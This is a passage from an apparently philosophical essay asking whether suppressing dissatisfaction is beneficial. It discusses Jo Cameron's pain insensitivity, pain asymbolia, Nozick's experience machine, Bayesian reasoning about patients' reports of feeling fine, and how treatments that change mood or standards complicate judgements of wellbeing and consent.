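But none of this applies until she starts comparing jobs. Suppose she looks for something better only when her situation feels worse than +1. Today, a job that feels like −2 makes her start looking. On the squeezed scale the same job feels like +5.2, and nothing can feel worse than +2, so she will never look for a better job, or for a better anything else. For the job to fall short again, her standard has to rise with her feelings, from +1 to +6.4. She can then be dissatisfied with the job while feeling rather well. If Pearce's proposal worked as he intends, people would still be dissatisfied when something fell short, but without the unpleasantness. If the treatment raised their feelings but not their standards, it would suppress dissatisfaction almost completely.

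The top row of the table, where a woman feels mildly good after her child has died, will bother many people more than the arithmetic. A hedonist can say that nothing of value is missing, but anyone who thinks grief should fit its object will want her feeling to be negative.

### Jo Cameron

Pearce's supporters often point to Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who seems to have lived a full life with little pain or anxiety. Doctors in Inverness became curious about her when she was 66, because she needed only paracetamol after a hand operation that normally hurts a good deal. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene, which makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She is also missing a stretch of DNA close by,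 in a gene the team named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than that of four other people.

She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Her doctors found her talkative, happy and optimistic. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander adds, in Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of a company that hoped to copy her condition, that she taught children with special needs and is on very good terms with her own two children. She has strong political opinions, goes to protests and says she cries at sad films. If this is accurate, she can think something is wrong and act on it without much distress, and Pearce needs this to be possible.

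She has fared worse physically. By the time she had a hip replaced at 65, the joint had severely degenerated, yet she said it had never hurt. She had burned and cut herself many times, often smelling burning flesh before she noticed an injury. She reported that her wounds healed with little or no scarring, but the doctors who examined her found multiple scars on her arms and the backs of her hands. According to Haseltine's *No Pain, FAAH-OUT*, she broke her arm roller-skating as a child and had no idea until her mother saw it hanging strangely. Business Insider's *A 71-year-old woman who described childbirth as ‘a tickle’* reports that James Cox, a geneticist who worked on her case, has called the condition "dangerous" for this reason.

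On Pearce's scale, a failing hip should have made Cameron noticeably less happy. Apparently it didn't, so she lost that warning along with the pain. Her moods might respond better to other events, but the questionnaires can't show whether they do. They count symptoms of anxiety and depression, so a person whose mood varied between +3 and +9 would score zero even on her worst day. To find out, researchers would have to ask Cameron how she felt several times a day for some months and compare her answers with what had happened to her.

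She may still feel some pain. Medical Xpress (2019) notes that she used gas during childbirth and sometimes takes paracetamol, and concludes that her pain is reduced, often to her detriment, but not absent. It suggests that her lack of anxiety may be the main explanation. If so, part of what makes her unusual is that she minds pain less.

### Pain that is absent and pain that nobody minds

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox et al., 2006) describes six people from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. They could feel touch, warmth and pressure normally. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them in early childhood, and most had broken bones or had bone infections. The researchers had first heard of a boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before he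 was 14, after jumping off a roof.

People with pain asymbolia, which usually follows brain damage, feel pain and can say where it is, but it doesn't trouble them. In *Asymbolia for pain* (1988), Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda tested six such patients, and none pulled away from painful stimuli in the normal way. This seems to be evidence against the idea that a warning can still work without the unpleasantness, because the patients had the warning but didn't act on it.

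However, the same patients did not react properly to threatening gestures either, and five of the six ignored spoken threats. The philosopher Colin Klein argues in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015) that they had stopped caring about what happened to their bodies in general. If he is right, they had lost more than the unpleasantness of pain, whereas a person who had lost only that would still care about her hand when she felt a painless warning in it.

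Pearce proposes replacing pain with a fall in pleasure. Neither the children in Pakistan nor the patients with asymbolia had such a replacement, and the patients had also lost something more than pain. Their injuries are good evidence that removing a warning is dangerous, but weak evidence about changing how a warning feels.

### How much one woman can establish

Cameron came to doctors' attention in her sixties, in good general health. Someone with the same condition who died at 12 of unnoticed appendicitis would not appear in the literature. Cameron has also spent her life among people with normal warning signals, such as her mother, who noticed her broken arm. We don't know how a family would manage if every member had her condition.

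The genetics is uncertain too. Cameron's son has the same deletion without the common variant and is partly insensitive to pain, while her mother and daughter lack the deletion and feel pain normally. This fits the team's explanation, but the pattern comes from only four people. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that cutting the same stretch of DNA out of human kidney cells reduced the activity of the FAAH gene by about half. This is fairly strong evidence that the deletion affects the gene, but no evidence that the gene made Cameron happy. The team also compared her skin cells with those of four other people and, according to Superinteressante's *DNA de mulher que não sente dor tem alterações*, found 797 genes that were unusually active and 348 that were unusually inactive, any of which might matter.

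Some evidence counts against the explanation. Alexander reports that a Twitter user searched the UK Biobank, a large British research database, and found a few other people with both of Cameron's mutations, none of whom was unusually resistant to pain. Nobody has reviewed that analysis, and it depends on how well the database records pain. Drugs that block the FAAH enzyme have also been disappointing. Mikaeili and colleagues note that none has reached the clinic after 20 years of work, and that one caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial, which researchers later traced to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

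### The Far Out Initiative

Michael Sparks founded the Far Out Initiative in 2023, in conversation with Pearce, to reproduce Cameron's condition. The company planned to silence FAAH and FAAH-OUT in adults at a clinic on a Caribbean island, using minicircles, small rings of DNA that would stop working after a while. Payments from wealthy early customers would help fund free or cheap treatment for people in chronic pain. A second project would have bred farm animals with similar mutations to reduce their suffering.

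The Far Out Initiative paused its work on minicircles in April 2024 because it doubted that they could deliver the genetic change, and it gave up the whole programme in May 2026. *An Update* (2026) explains why. A Pfizer drug had raised people's anandamide about tenfold without relieving the pain of arthritis. Cameron's brain had developed under the influence of her genes from before birth, so changing an adult's blood chemistry would probably not have the same effect. The company also conceded that it should have taken the Biobank carriers seriously from the start. It now believes that the old plan, had it worked, would have caused "sedation" by dulling people's responses to everything.

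That last admission matters most here because the people who made it want to abolish suffering, so they had good reason to hope it was wrong. But nobody received the treatment it describes, so it is a considered opinion rather than a result.

The Far Out Initiative now wants to aim focused ultrasound at four brain circuits that it links to chronic suffering, reducing their constant activity while leaving normal reactions to real threats alone. This is closer to adjusting an alarm than to raising mood overall. The company's *Valence Engineering* says that reversible stimulation will come before anything lasting, and acknowledges that the choice of circuits may be partly wrong. But the ultrasound would pass through "cranial windows", pieces of skull that surgeons replace with a material that lets sound through. Patients would therefore need surgery even for stimulation that might wear off in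 an hour.

None of this has begun in patients. The company has a founder, three other named members and some advisers, and is still recruiting the scientists who would do the work. In May 2026 it was asking donors for $100,000 and had $20 in its account on the fundraising site Manifund.

### Would a gentle warning be enough?

Pain may work as a warning because it is hard to ignore. Paul Brand, a surgeon, treated people with leprosy who kept injuring their hands and feet because the disease had destroyed the nerves that carry pain. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey, he describes his team's attempts to build a substitute. They fitted gloves and shoes with pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light, but patients who noticed the signal carried on if they wanted to finish what they were doing. The team then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that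 could still feel. Some patients switched the system off before a job that would have triggered it, and switched it on again afterwards. Brand concluded that a warning has to be unpleasant and that the patient must not be able to turn it off.

This is a surgeon's recollection of a device that failed, and better engineers might have built one that worked. Still, it is the most direct evidence we have that people will override a painless alarm, including those who know exactly what the injury will do to them.

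Pearce reasonably replies that Brand's patients lost only some peace and quiet when the buzzer sounded, whereas someone who fell from 95 to 75 would lose something she was enjoying and would have a reason to get it back. Like Olds's rats, she could make an effort without being miserable. Pearce adds that drugs acting on dopamine tend to make animals explore more and find more things rewarding, so being happier need not make a person lazier.

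But people get used to things. A woman who has lived at 95 for years might come to find 75 dreadful, and then she would be suffering again despite the higher number. Or she might not mind the fall at all, in which case she could ignore it as easily as the patients ignored the buzzer. Pearce's proposal works only if she still finds 75 pleasant but wants 95 enough to go to some trouble for it. People do act this way in small matters, as when a cook adds salt to a sauce that is already good. It is less clear that anyone would go through a divorce to improve a life that was already pleasant, although on Pearce's scale the divorce would be more bearable too.

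Dissatisfaction probably doesn't need to be as strong as pain to work as a warning, because a woman in the wrong job can consider leaving more than once. If she picks the better job 73 per cent of the time on the squeezed scale, the chance that she decides to stay three times in a row is about 2 per cent, provided the decisions are independent. Milder dissatisfaction could also be triggered more readily, since each false alarm would cause her less suffering.

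External reminders therefore look more promising for jobs and marriages than they were for leprosy. A woman could arrange to review her job with a friend every January, whatever her mood. However, the friend can't make her act, and somebody has to decide beforehand which questions to ask. No sensor can measure whether a marriage has gone stale the way one can measure the pressure on a foot.

### Why not more dissatisfaction?

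People who oppose lowering dissatisfaction seldom propose raising it. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord would find this suspicious. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they suggest that when many people think changing a quantity such as human intelligence in one direction would have bad consequences, we should ask them whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If they think so, they must believe that the present level is at or near the best, and they should explain why. If they cannot, we should suspect that they simply prefer what they are used to.

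Pearce makes a similar point by imagining aliens who live in lifelong bliss and asking whether we would urge them to bring back suffering. Few people would, but Pearce stipulates that the aliens' civilisation is thriving, so the example doesn't answer the worry that happy creatures would fail to notice their problems.

Bostrom and Ord accept that their reversal test can be answered with good reasons for leaving a trait at its current level. Evolution may have set that level sensibly, or changing it may be risky or expensive. The evolutionary reason is weak for dissatisfaction because, as with anxiety, the inherited level may not suit the person who feels it. Risk is a much better reason, because an operation can go wrong and a person whose treatment has made her complacent may notice the problem only after others do.

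We can adapt a further step that Bostrom and Ord use to separate such costs from mere habit. Suppose something in the water is about to make everyone more dissatisfied, and a safe, permanent treatment will cancel the effect. We would presumably take it. Years later the water clears, and the treatment now leaves us less dissatisfied than people are today. Restoring the old level would require another procedure. The risk of intervening now counts in favour of leaving things alone, so anyone who still wants to go back needs some other reason. One might be that people had begun to stay in jobs and marriages they would once have left.

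It is reasonable to think that a moderate level of dissatisfaction could be better than either extreme, since a person, like the agents in Dubey and colleagues' simulations, can be too easily pleased or impossible to please. But this gives no reason to think that our own level is the right one, or that the right level is the same for everybody. Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (2016) observes that people of average mood think naturally cheerful people wear rose-tinted glasses, while the cheerful think everyone else is too gloomy. Neither group can tell from its own mood which of them is right.

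The test is much harder to answer if we ask only about the unpleasantness. Suppose two women notice the same problems and act on them equally fast, but one feels worse in the meantime. Hardly anyone would advise the other to feel worse too, unless they think certain wrongs and losses ought to hurt. For everyone else, the remaining dispute with Pearce is whether a person can feel less bad and still notice the same problems and act on them as fast.

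### What would answer the question

Researchers could begin by studying people who naturally suffer less. Habib and colleagues put the frequency of the weaker FAAH variant at 26 per cent, so roughly 7 per cent of people should have two copies of it (0.26 × 0.26). The variant's effect on mood may be slight, but it has millions of carriers, and Pearce's hyperthymic people could provide a stronger contrast. Researchers would have to compare people facing the same setback, such as workers whose employer has cut everyone's pay, and record who noticed, who looked for other work and how long it took. Comparing only how often cheerful and average people leave their jobs would not be enough, because cheerful people may have better jobs. Medical records could show whether cheerful people see a doctor later for the same kinds of tumour.

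Only an experiment could show what happens when someone's range of feeling changes in adulthood. Volunteers who had received either a treatment that raised their baseline mood or a sham treatment could do several paid tasks over a period of months, while one of the tasks gradually became a bad deal. They would report their feelings several times a day. If the treated group felt better throughout, had smaller or equal dips in mood when the task got worse, and switched away from it as soon as the others did, that would be the first real evidence for Pearce's view that dips in well-being can replace suffering as a warning. If they could say that the task had become a bad deal but stayed with it anyway, Brand's conclusion from leprosy patients, that people ignore warnings that don't hurt, would apply to dissatisfaction too.

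Cox, whose work on Cameron started much of this research, thinks gene therapy for pain will come eventually. In Kauno diena's *Kaip palengvinti žmonių kančias?*, he says the real questions are who will get it and where to draw the line between ending chronic pain and removing a vital signal. With pain, doctors can at least examine the hip for damage the patient doesn't feel.

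## Why feeling fine does not show that life has improved

An X-ray can show doctors a ruined hip that the patient does not feel, but no scan can show whether her marriage or career is going well, so they usually ask her whether a treatment has improved her life. If she says she feels fine, we can doubt that this settles the matter, for two separate reasons. First, how well a life goes may depend on more than how it feels, in which case she could feel fine and be no better off. Second, if the treatment acts on the mood she answers from, she might give the same answer whether or not anything else had changed. Hedonists have to reject the first reason, but they can consistently accept the second.

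### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give a person any experience she likes. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believes that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asks whether we would plug in for life. He expects us to refuse, and infers that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

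Nozick suggests that we want to do things, not just experience doing them, that we want to be a certain kind of person, and that we want contact with a reality that people did not make. Suppressing dissatisfaction threatens these things much less than his experience machine does. A woman whose implant makes her content with a bad marriage still has a real husband and goes to a real job.

In a later passage, from 1989, that is closer to her case, Nozick writes that we want our important emotions to be "based upon facts that hold and to be fitting". He says we would not wish our children a life of great satisfaction if it depended on their not knowing that their partner had affairs and their friends only pretended to admire their work. The woman with the implant, however, may know all about her husband's affairs and not mind them. Her beliefs would then be true, but her mood still wouldn't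 fit the facts.

Nozick limits his argument in two ways that matter for patients. He asks whether life on the experience machine would be the best life, or tie for best, and sets aside whether it would be better than a life of torture. He also thinks limited use of the machine could be quite acceptable. So someone can agree with him and still think a severely ill person should accept an implant that lifts her mood.

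Desire theorists can usually object to the experience machine easily, because most people want real friends and not just the feeling of having them. Suppression is harder for them to object to. If the woman still wants a better marriage, her desire is unfulfilled however cheerful she is. But the implant may remove the desire along with the dissatisfaction, and then a theorist who counts only her present desires has no grounds to object. He would have to give weight to what she wanted before, or to what she would want if she thought about it without the implant.

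Defenders of objective goods don't have this problem. They can say that her life is worse without a loving marriage, whether or not she wants one. But many of them also count enjoyment as a good, so they can accept that the implant has improved her life in one respect, even though her life still lacks something important.

### Had the patient's life improved?

The Dutch ethicist Maartje Schermer applied these theories to Denys's patient, who felt very happy although her compulsions had not eased. A hedonist would say that the stimulation had made her life better. Schermer disagrees, and points out that the electrode is cruder than Nozick's machine because it can make the patient happy without giving her any experiences to be happy about. Yet Schermer thinks that a purely objective assessment, which might look at whether the patient could work or keep up her friendships, would give too little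 weight to the patient's own view.

Schermer therefore prefers Sumner's theory, on which the patient's satisfaction with her life counts if she is informed about it and judges it by her own values. Schermer thinks a patient who understood that the current had produced her mood, and that her compulsions were as bad as ever, would probably conclude that the mood added little to her satisfaction with her life as a whole. Such a life seems to Schermer like living an illusion. She concludes that the patient's wellbeing had probably not improved, though it might have.

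The weak step in this argument is the guess about what an informed patient would conclude. Denys's patient almost certainly knew whether she was still performing her rituals, and she asked him to leave the settings alone. Schermer concedes that a patient might reasonably prefer being happy with OCD to being anxious and miserable with it. If the patient is well informed and judges that her life goes better with the current on, then according to Sumner's theory it does.

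The patient may have been judging by her own values, or the current may have changed those as well. Schermer does not think that people's goals stop being their own when they adapt them to an illness, because that standard would be too high. But she accepts that a judgement based on values implanted by the stimulation would not count. Nobody recorded enough about this patient to say whether her values were still her own.

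Schermer also mentions that the patient's happiness might have been recovery from depression, which often accompanies OCD. If so, the current had relieved one of her two illnesses, and her happiness would need no special justification.

### The hedonist reply

Hedonists have to explain why so many people would refuse the machine, and recent surveys help them to some extent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reviews these surveys, including a 2014 study by Dan Weijers in which 84 per cent of participants refused to plug in. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the thought experiment excludes, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Others said that they had responsibilities to other people, which may be a good reason to refuse but is not evidence that life in the machine would be bad for them.

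Philosophers are apparently no better than other people at following the instructions in the experience machine thought experiment. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that, among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of other people had ignored some feature of the story or added one of their own.

Status quo bias, a preference for the familiar, may also play a part. Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to expose it. Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American students to imagine that they had been on a machine all along, and whether they would leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose to leave, compared with 13 per cent of those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the lower figure, which makes the bias look larger than it probably is. The prison story also gave people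 a good reason to stay, since leaving would make their lives much worse.

Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life on a machine, and 55 per cent chose the machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that each of his groups had only about 80 people, so the true figure could easily lie between 44 and 66 per cent. We therefore can't conclude that most people would choose the machine for someone else.

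Rowland then asked 81 people about a man called Boris, who would be equally happy on the machine and off it. More than 90 per cent said that he should choose the real life. However, they were not given the option of saying that the two lives were equally good. Boris would also lose no happiness by choosing reality, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism had a reason to choose it for him. The result suggests that most people think reality is worth something, but not that they would accept much unhappiness to get it.

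Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, questions whether these intuitions are about wellbeing. This is a reasonable worry, because someone may refuse the machine out of duty, pride or dislike of being in a tank.

### A pill instead of a machine

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven ran the survey closest to suppression, replacing the experience machine with a pill. While 29 per cent of their participants said they would use the machine, 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89 per cent would take one that improved their general functioning.

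People may simply find a pill less alarming than the machine's tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that a person on the machine loses contact with the world, whereas a person on the pill still sees it as it is and only feels better about it than her situation warrants. The survey therefore tests how much people care about having feelings that fit their situation. Respondents split almost evenly on whether they would give up such feelings for pleasure.

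With opinion split 53 to 47 per cent, it is hard to argue against suppression by appealing to what everybody thinks. The split doesn't show that the 53 per cent who accepted the pill are right, since people can be wrong about what is good for them, and some of the 47 per cent may have refused only because they were worried about addiction. Hindriks and Douven also asked only about pleasure in general. Fewer people might have accepted a pill that stopped them from minding a violent husband or an unpaid debt, but the study didn't ask about one.

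The popularity of the functioning pill suggests that people would rather become better at dealing with their lives than just feel better about them. A hedonist can accept this, because people who function well tend to enjoy themselves more.

These surveys do not refute hedonism, and the experience machine alone is not enough to show that a contented patient is no better off. But even a hedonist has reasons to find out whether a patient's circumstances have improved. A debt the patient ignores this year may ruin her in three years, and a device that keeps her happy may fail.

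### How much the answer tells us

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a woman's circumstances have improved, and the doctor's only new information is that the woman says she feels fine. The numbers in this example are invented.

Before asking, the doctor puts the chance of improvement at 0.30. From experience with people whose minds nobody has altered, she knows that 80 per cent of those whose circumstances have improved say they are fine, and that 20 per cent of the others do. Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

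P(improved, given "fine") = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

So the answer doubles the chance, from 0.30 to 0.63. Now suppose that the woman has had a treatment that suppresses dissatisfaction. With this treatment, 95 per cent of people whose circumstances have improved say they are fine, but so do 90 per cent of the others:

P(improved, given "fine") = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 = 0.31

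People say they feel fine both when their lives have improved and when an intervention has only suppressed their dissatisfaction, so the doctor has learned almost nothing about which has happened. This is true even though nobody has lied to her and they may all be right about how they feel.

Depression can cause the opposite problem. Suppose that only 10 per cent of depressed people whose circumstances have improved say they are fine, compared with 5 per cent of those whose circumstances have not. The table shows what the doctor should conclude in each case, starting from a 30 per cent chance that the patient's circumstances have improved.

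| | Chance of improvement if she says she is fine | Chance of improvement if she says she is not |
|---|---|---|
| No illness or treatment | 63% | 10% |
| Suppressed dissatisfaction | 31% | 18% |
| Depression | 46% | 29% |

When a depressed woman says that she isn't fine, her doctor learns hardly anything about her circumstances, because she would probably have said so whatever they were. If treatment cures her depression, her answers become much more informative. An intervention on mood can therefore make a person's reports more informative or less, and we can't tell which it has done just from her being more cheerful.

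Complaints are still worth listening to after suppression. If a woman with the treatment says that something is wrong, the chance that her circumstances have improved falls from 30 to 18 per cent. On these figures, only 85 in 1,000 people with the treatment complain, so a doctor who hears a complaint should not put it down to a fault in the device.

Asking again adds little evidence. Even if ten answers of "fine" were independent, they would raise the chance only to 42 per cent, which is lower than the chance after a single such answer from someone without the treatment. They would not be independent, because the same implant influences all ten. For the same reason, a company could collect enthusiastic reports from thousands of customers and still know little about whether their lives had changed.

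The doctor may have other reasons to think the woman's life has improved. If a good trial had shown that the treatment improves people's circumstances in 80 per cent of cases, the doctor could start with a probability of 0.80, and the woman's answer would raise it to 0.81. The doctor would be right to expect that the woman was better off, but nearly all of her confidence would come from the trial.

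How much an answer of "fine" shows depends on the gap between the two percentages, which nobody has measured for real treatments. Electrodes and antidepressants might narrow the gap greatly in some patients and slightly, or not at all, in others. The figures of 95 and 90 per cent describe a very strong treatment. If suppression raised them only to 90 and 40 per cent, an answer of "fine" would still raise the chance that life has improved to 49 per cent.

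### Whether she really feels fine

The woman's answer is still good evidence about her mood. If an electrode makes her cheerful and she says so, she has described the effect correctly. Doctors would need a good reason to disbelieve her. For a hedonist, her answer is also direct evidence about how well her life is going at that moment.

Emotional blunting can lead people to report feeling fine even though their lives have not improved. "Fine" often means only that nothing is the matter, and someone who feels very little may say it for that reason. Suppose a woman's mood is 3 out of 10 on half her days and 9 on the other half, and she calls a day fine if it reaches 5. Her average is 6, and half her days are fine. A drug then keeps her at 5 every day. She now reports that every day is fine, but her average has fallen to 5, so a hedonist would say she has lost a sixth of her happiness.

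A doctor could avoid this mistake by asking about pleasure as well as distress, such as whether the patient still looks forward to things or when she last laughed. Even then, she may struggle to describe a loss of feeling while it lasts. Hypomania can also make such reports unreliable, as it apparently did for the man with Parkinson's disease who denied feeling euphoric when he couldn't stop laughing.

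### When the standard moves

A person can give the same answer to a questionnaire twice and mean different things by it. Researchers who study quality of life call this response shift. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz described three forms of it, in which a person changes her standards, her values, or her understanding of what the question is about. A woman who rated her health at 6 out of 10 before a stroke might rate it 6 again a year later because she now counts walking to the shops as good health.

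We can see the difficulty with a simple formula of our own, in which a person compares her situation with a standard:

rating = 5 + situation − standard

Suppose a woman rates her life at 5 when her situation matches her standard, and one point lower for each point it falls short. If her situation is worth 4 and her standard is 6, she rates her life at 3. Her rating will rise to 5 if her situation improves to 6, but also if her situation stays the same and a treatment lowers her standard to 4. Researchers sometimes try to tell these cases apart by asking people, after a treatment, to rate their old lives again.

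| | Rating before | Rating after | Old life, rated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her situation improves from 4 to 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Her standard falls from 6 to 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

If a treatment has only lowered a woman's standard for a good life, she will now rate her old life as highly as her present one. Equal ratings would be a useful sign of suppression, but they depend on her memory. People who expect a treatment to work may remember the past as worse than it was, and a woman in a wonderful mood may find her old life dreary by comparison. Her ratings would then suggest an improvement that never happened.

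Standards can rise as well. The OCD patient who noticed after DBS that she had no friends could easily have rated her social life lower because she was recovering. So neither a fall nor a rise in satisfaction is enough to show whether a treatment has worked.

Not every response shift is an error. The woman who had a stroke may have discovered that she cares more about her grandchildren than about hiking, and she may really be as content as she says. But her two ratings are weak evidence of whether her health has changed.

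### Learning to want less

Philosophers worry about a similar change in what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. An adaptive preference is, roughly, one that someone has because her options are limited. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who have been poor all their lives may learn to want very little. A government that looked only at their satisfaction might see no reason to help them.

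Suppression can have the same result even when a person has many options. A woman on low pay might stop wanting a rise because she has given up hope of one, or because a drug has made her content without it. Offering her better pay for the same work would help to tell these cases apart. She would probably be delighted if she had only given up hope, so indifference would give us more reason to suspect the drug. But a drug that only stopped her from looking for something better might not stop her from accepting it, so the test would miss milder cases.

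The philosopher Jessica Begon thinks that people use "adaptive preference" in two senses and often confuse them. In one sense, the preference is irrational and a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it. In the other, it is a poor guide to what society owes them. A man who uses a wheelchair may reasonably have no wish to travel, but the bus company might still have a duty to let him on its buses.

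This distinction helps us judge suppression because we can apply the second sense without deciding whether the person is well off. Suppose the underpaid woman takes the drug, sleeps better and sincerely stops caring about her pay. She may even be right that her life has improved, but her employer still owes her the money, and her contentment does not excuse him from paying it.

### Disabled people who say that their lives are good

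If we discount a person's contentment whenever her circumstances look bad to us, we may do her a serious injustice. Disabled people often face this. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox* (1999), and just over half of those with serious and persistent disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Outsiders are often surprised by such answers and assume that disabled people are hiding their unhappiness or have forgotten what they are missing.

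The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends taking these reports seriously. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (Barnes, 2009), she argues that a disability is not a sub-optimal feature of a person, although she allows that it may be a harm in a restricted sense. On her view, a physical disability does not by itself make someone worse off overall, and where disabled people do fare worse, much of the cause is how others treat them. She has also argued against dismissing their contentment as an adaptive preference. In a reply to her critics Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, Barnes (2016) adds that they overlook the distinctive questions about knowledge that arise when we discuss a marginalised group.

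Critics of her view think that some disabilities, particularly intellectual ones, make a person's life worse. One can also believe a disabled woman who says that she has a good life and still think that her disability may have made it worse in some ways. But neither point is a reason to doubt that her life is good, and she plainly knows more about it than someone who has only imagined it.

*Disability, rationality, and justice* (Begon, 2018) acknowledges that we wrong people whom others already ignore if we mistrust them, but also that people sometimes adapt to mistreatment and say they are satisfied. If we always took their word for it, some injustices would go unnoticed.

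When a patient with an implant says she is happy, the reason not to rely on her answer is how the implant works. That reason would apply even if her answer surprised no one. Distrusting her only because her happiness is surprising would be the same prejudice as an outsider's doubt that people in wheelchairs are happy because he can't imagine being happy in one. His doubt reflects the limits of his own imagination.

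When a woman loses the use of her legs through a spinal injury, nothing has acted directly on the mood or judgement she uses to assess her life. She may become content because she has learned new skills, rearranged her house, and found work and friends that suit her, in which case her contentment has a good deal to do with her circumstances. She is also likely to go on complaining about broken lifts, bad doctors and people who talk over her head, which is strong evidence that her answers about her life still depend on what happens to her. There is therefore no reason to move her out of the top row of the table in the invented example.

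An implant can make a woman content without any of this having happened. If she then stops complaining about things that still harm her, we have a specific reason to doubt her contentment as evidence about them. We would have the same reason to doubt her misery if the implant were known to make people miserable. People who distrust disabled people's reports of happiness but readily believe their reports of unhappiness don't apply this standard evenly, because they judge each report by whether they expected it.

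Real cases are not always so clear. A brain injury may affect both a person's legs and her mood, and a disabled person can get used to poor care, as anyone can. Many people who receive implants are disabled by their illnesses, and doctors have often ignored them too. Doctors should therefore doubt such a patient's account as little as possible. Her mood may be a poor guide to whether her compulsions have eased, but she is still the best source on what they are like, whether the device hurts and what she wants from her treatment.

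### Evidence that would count

To find out whether someone's circumstances have improved, we need evidence that the treatment couldn't have produced just by making her content. Tests of memory or attention are a poor substitute. *Whose well-being?*, a paper on the enhancement of healthy people, warns that a higher test score need not mean a happier or more meaningful life. It also criticises treating a person's biology while ignoring her circumstances, and cites the *World Happiness Report*, in which income, social support, health, freedom, generosity and corruption together explained 75.5 per cent of the variation between countries' happiness rankings in 2012. This suggests that circumstances matter, although we can't infer from differences between countries what would help a particular person.

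Doctors could start by measuring her functioning, such as how many hours a day she spends on rituals, whether she pays her bills and whether she can leave the house. It would be best to choose the measures with her before treatment, when she can say what she hopes will change. This prevents outsiders from imposing their own idea of a good life, and it keeps a record of her original goals in case her standards later fall. If she wanted to visit her sister again and now does so every week, something besides her mood has improved.

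How well a person functions can also be misleading. Some families of lobotomy patients were pleased with a relative who had gone back to work, and a person may work harder because she no longer minds being exploited. Doctors would also have to know whether she had chosen the work and could still refuse it.

Other people can describe her relationships, though their own interests may bias their accounts. A husband who found his wife's complaints tiresome might report that the marriage has never been better. It is more useful to ask him and her sister, separately, about particular events, such as when the couple last ate together or whether she still objects when he spends her money.

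The invented example shows how much such evidence could add. Suppose the woman with suppressed dissatisfaction says she is fine, and the doctor puts the chance that her circumstances have improved at 31 per cent. Her sister then says that the marriage has improved, which she would say in 80 per cent of cases where the woman's circumstances had improved and in 30 per cent of the others. The chance rises to 55 per cent. It rises again to 81 per cent if bank statements show that her debts have shrunk, which they would show in 70 per cent of improved cases and 20 per cent of the others. The calculation assumes that the sister hasn't seen the bank statements and that the evidence is otherwise independent. If so, these two pieces of evidence raise the chance far more than ten reports that she feels fine.

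It would be particularly informative to see how she responds when something new goes wrong, such as her landlord doubling the rent or a colleague starting to take credit for her work. If she is annoyed and does something about it, her dissatisfaction is evidently still working, and her contentment with the rest of her life deserves more trust. If she notices but lets it pass, we need to know whether she let such things pass before treatment. Some people are easy-going by nature, so we have to compare her reaction with how she reacted in the past, not with how the doctor would react.

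Researchers shouldn't harm people to see what happens. They could ask a patient to keep a diary before and after treatment, and compare how she reacted to similar events. They could also use harmless tests, such as a bill with a small mistake in it, if she had agreed to this in advance. A single missed mistake would mean little, because everybody overlooks things.

If the device is adjustable, doctors can also ask her about her life while it is off. They need to time this carefully, because her mood will probably change long before her compulsions do. Her answers with the device off are not necessarily the true ones either. If she becomes depressed without the current, she may think her life hopeless for reasons that have nothing to do with her life. Doctors would also need a strong justification for making her miserable to take a measurement.

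Her answers with the device on and off are most useful when they agree. If she says both times that she sees more of her friends and that her husband has stopped shouting at her, the current is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If she says so only when the device is on, the doctor should find out what has happened at home before deciding which answer to believe. This comparison is harder with a drug, which may take weeks to wear off and cause withdrawal symptoms that lower her mood. It is impossible after a lesion, so her doctors would have to record what she says is wrong with her life before the surgeon operates.

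## Consent before, during and after the change

Doctors need a patient's consent before they treat her, but her opinion of the treatment may change once it starts to work. Beforehand, she still has the concerns that the treatment may remove, but she does not know what losing them will be like. During treatment, and after she has got used to the result, she knows what it is like, but the treatment may have shaped her opinion of it.

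### Agreeing to lose a concern

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), examines choices whose results people can't properly imagine in advance. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could only learn by having it, as tasting durian does, and also changes what she cares about. Having a first child often does both. In another of Paul's examples, someone has the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires all love it and would never go back, but they are judging as vampires, so their enthusiasm is little help to a human who finds the idea of drinking blood revolting.

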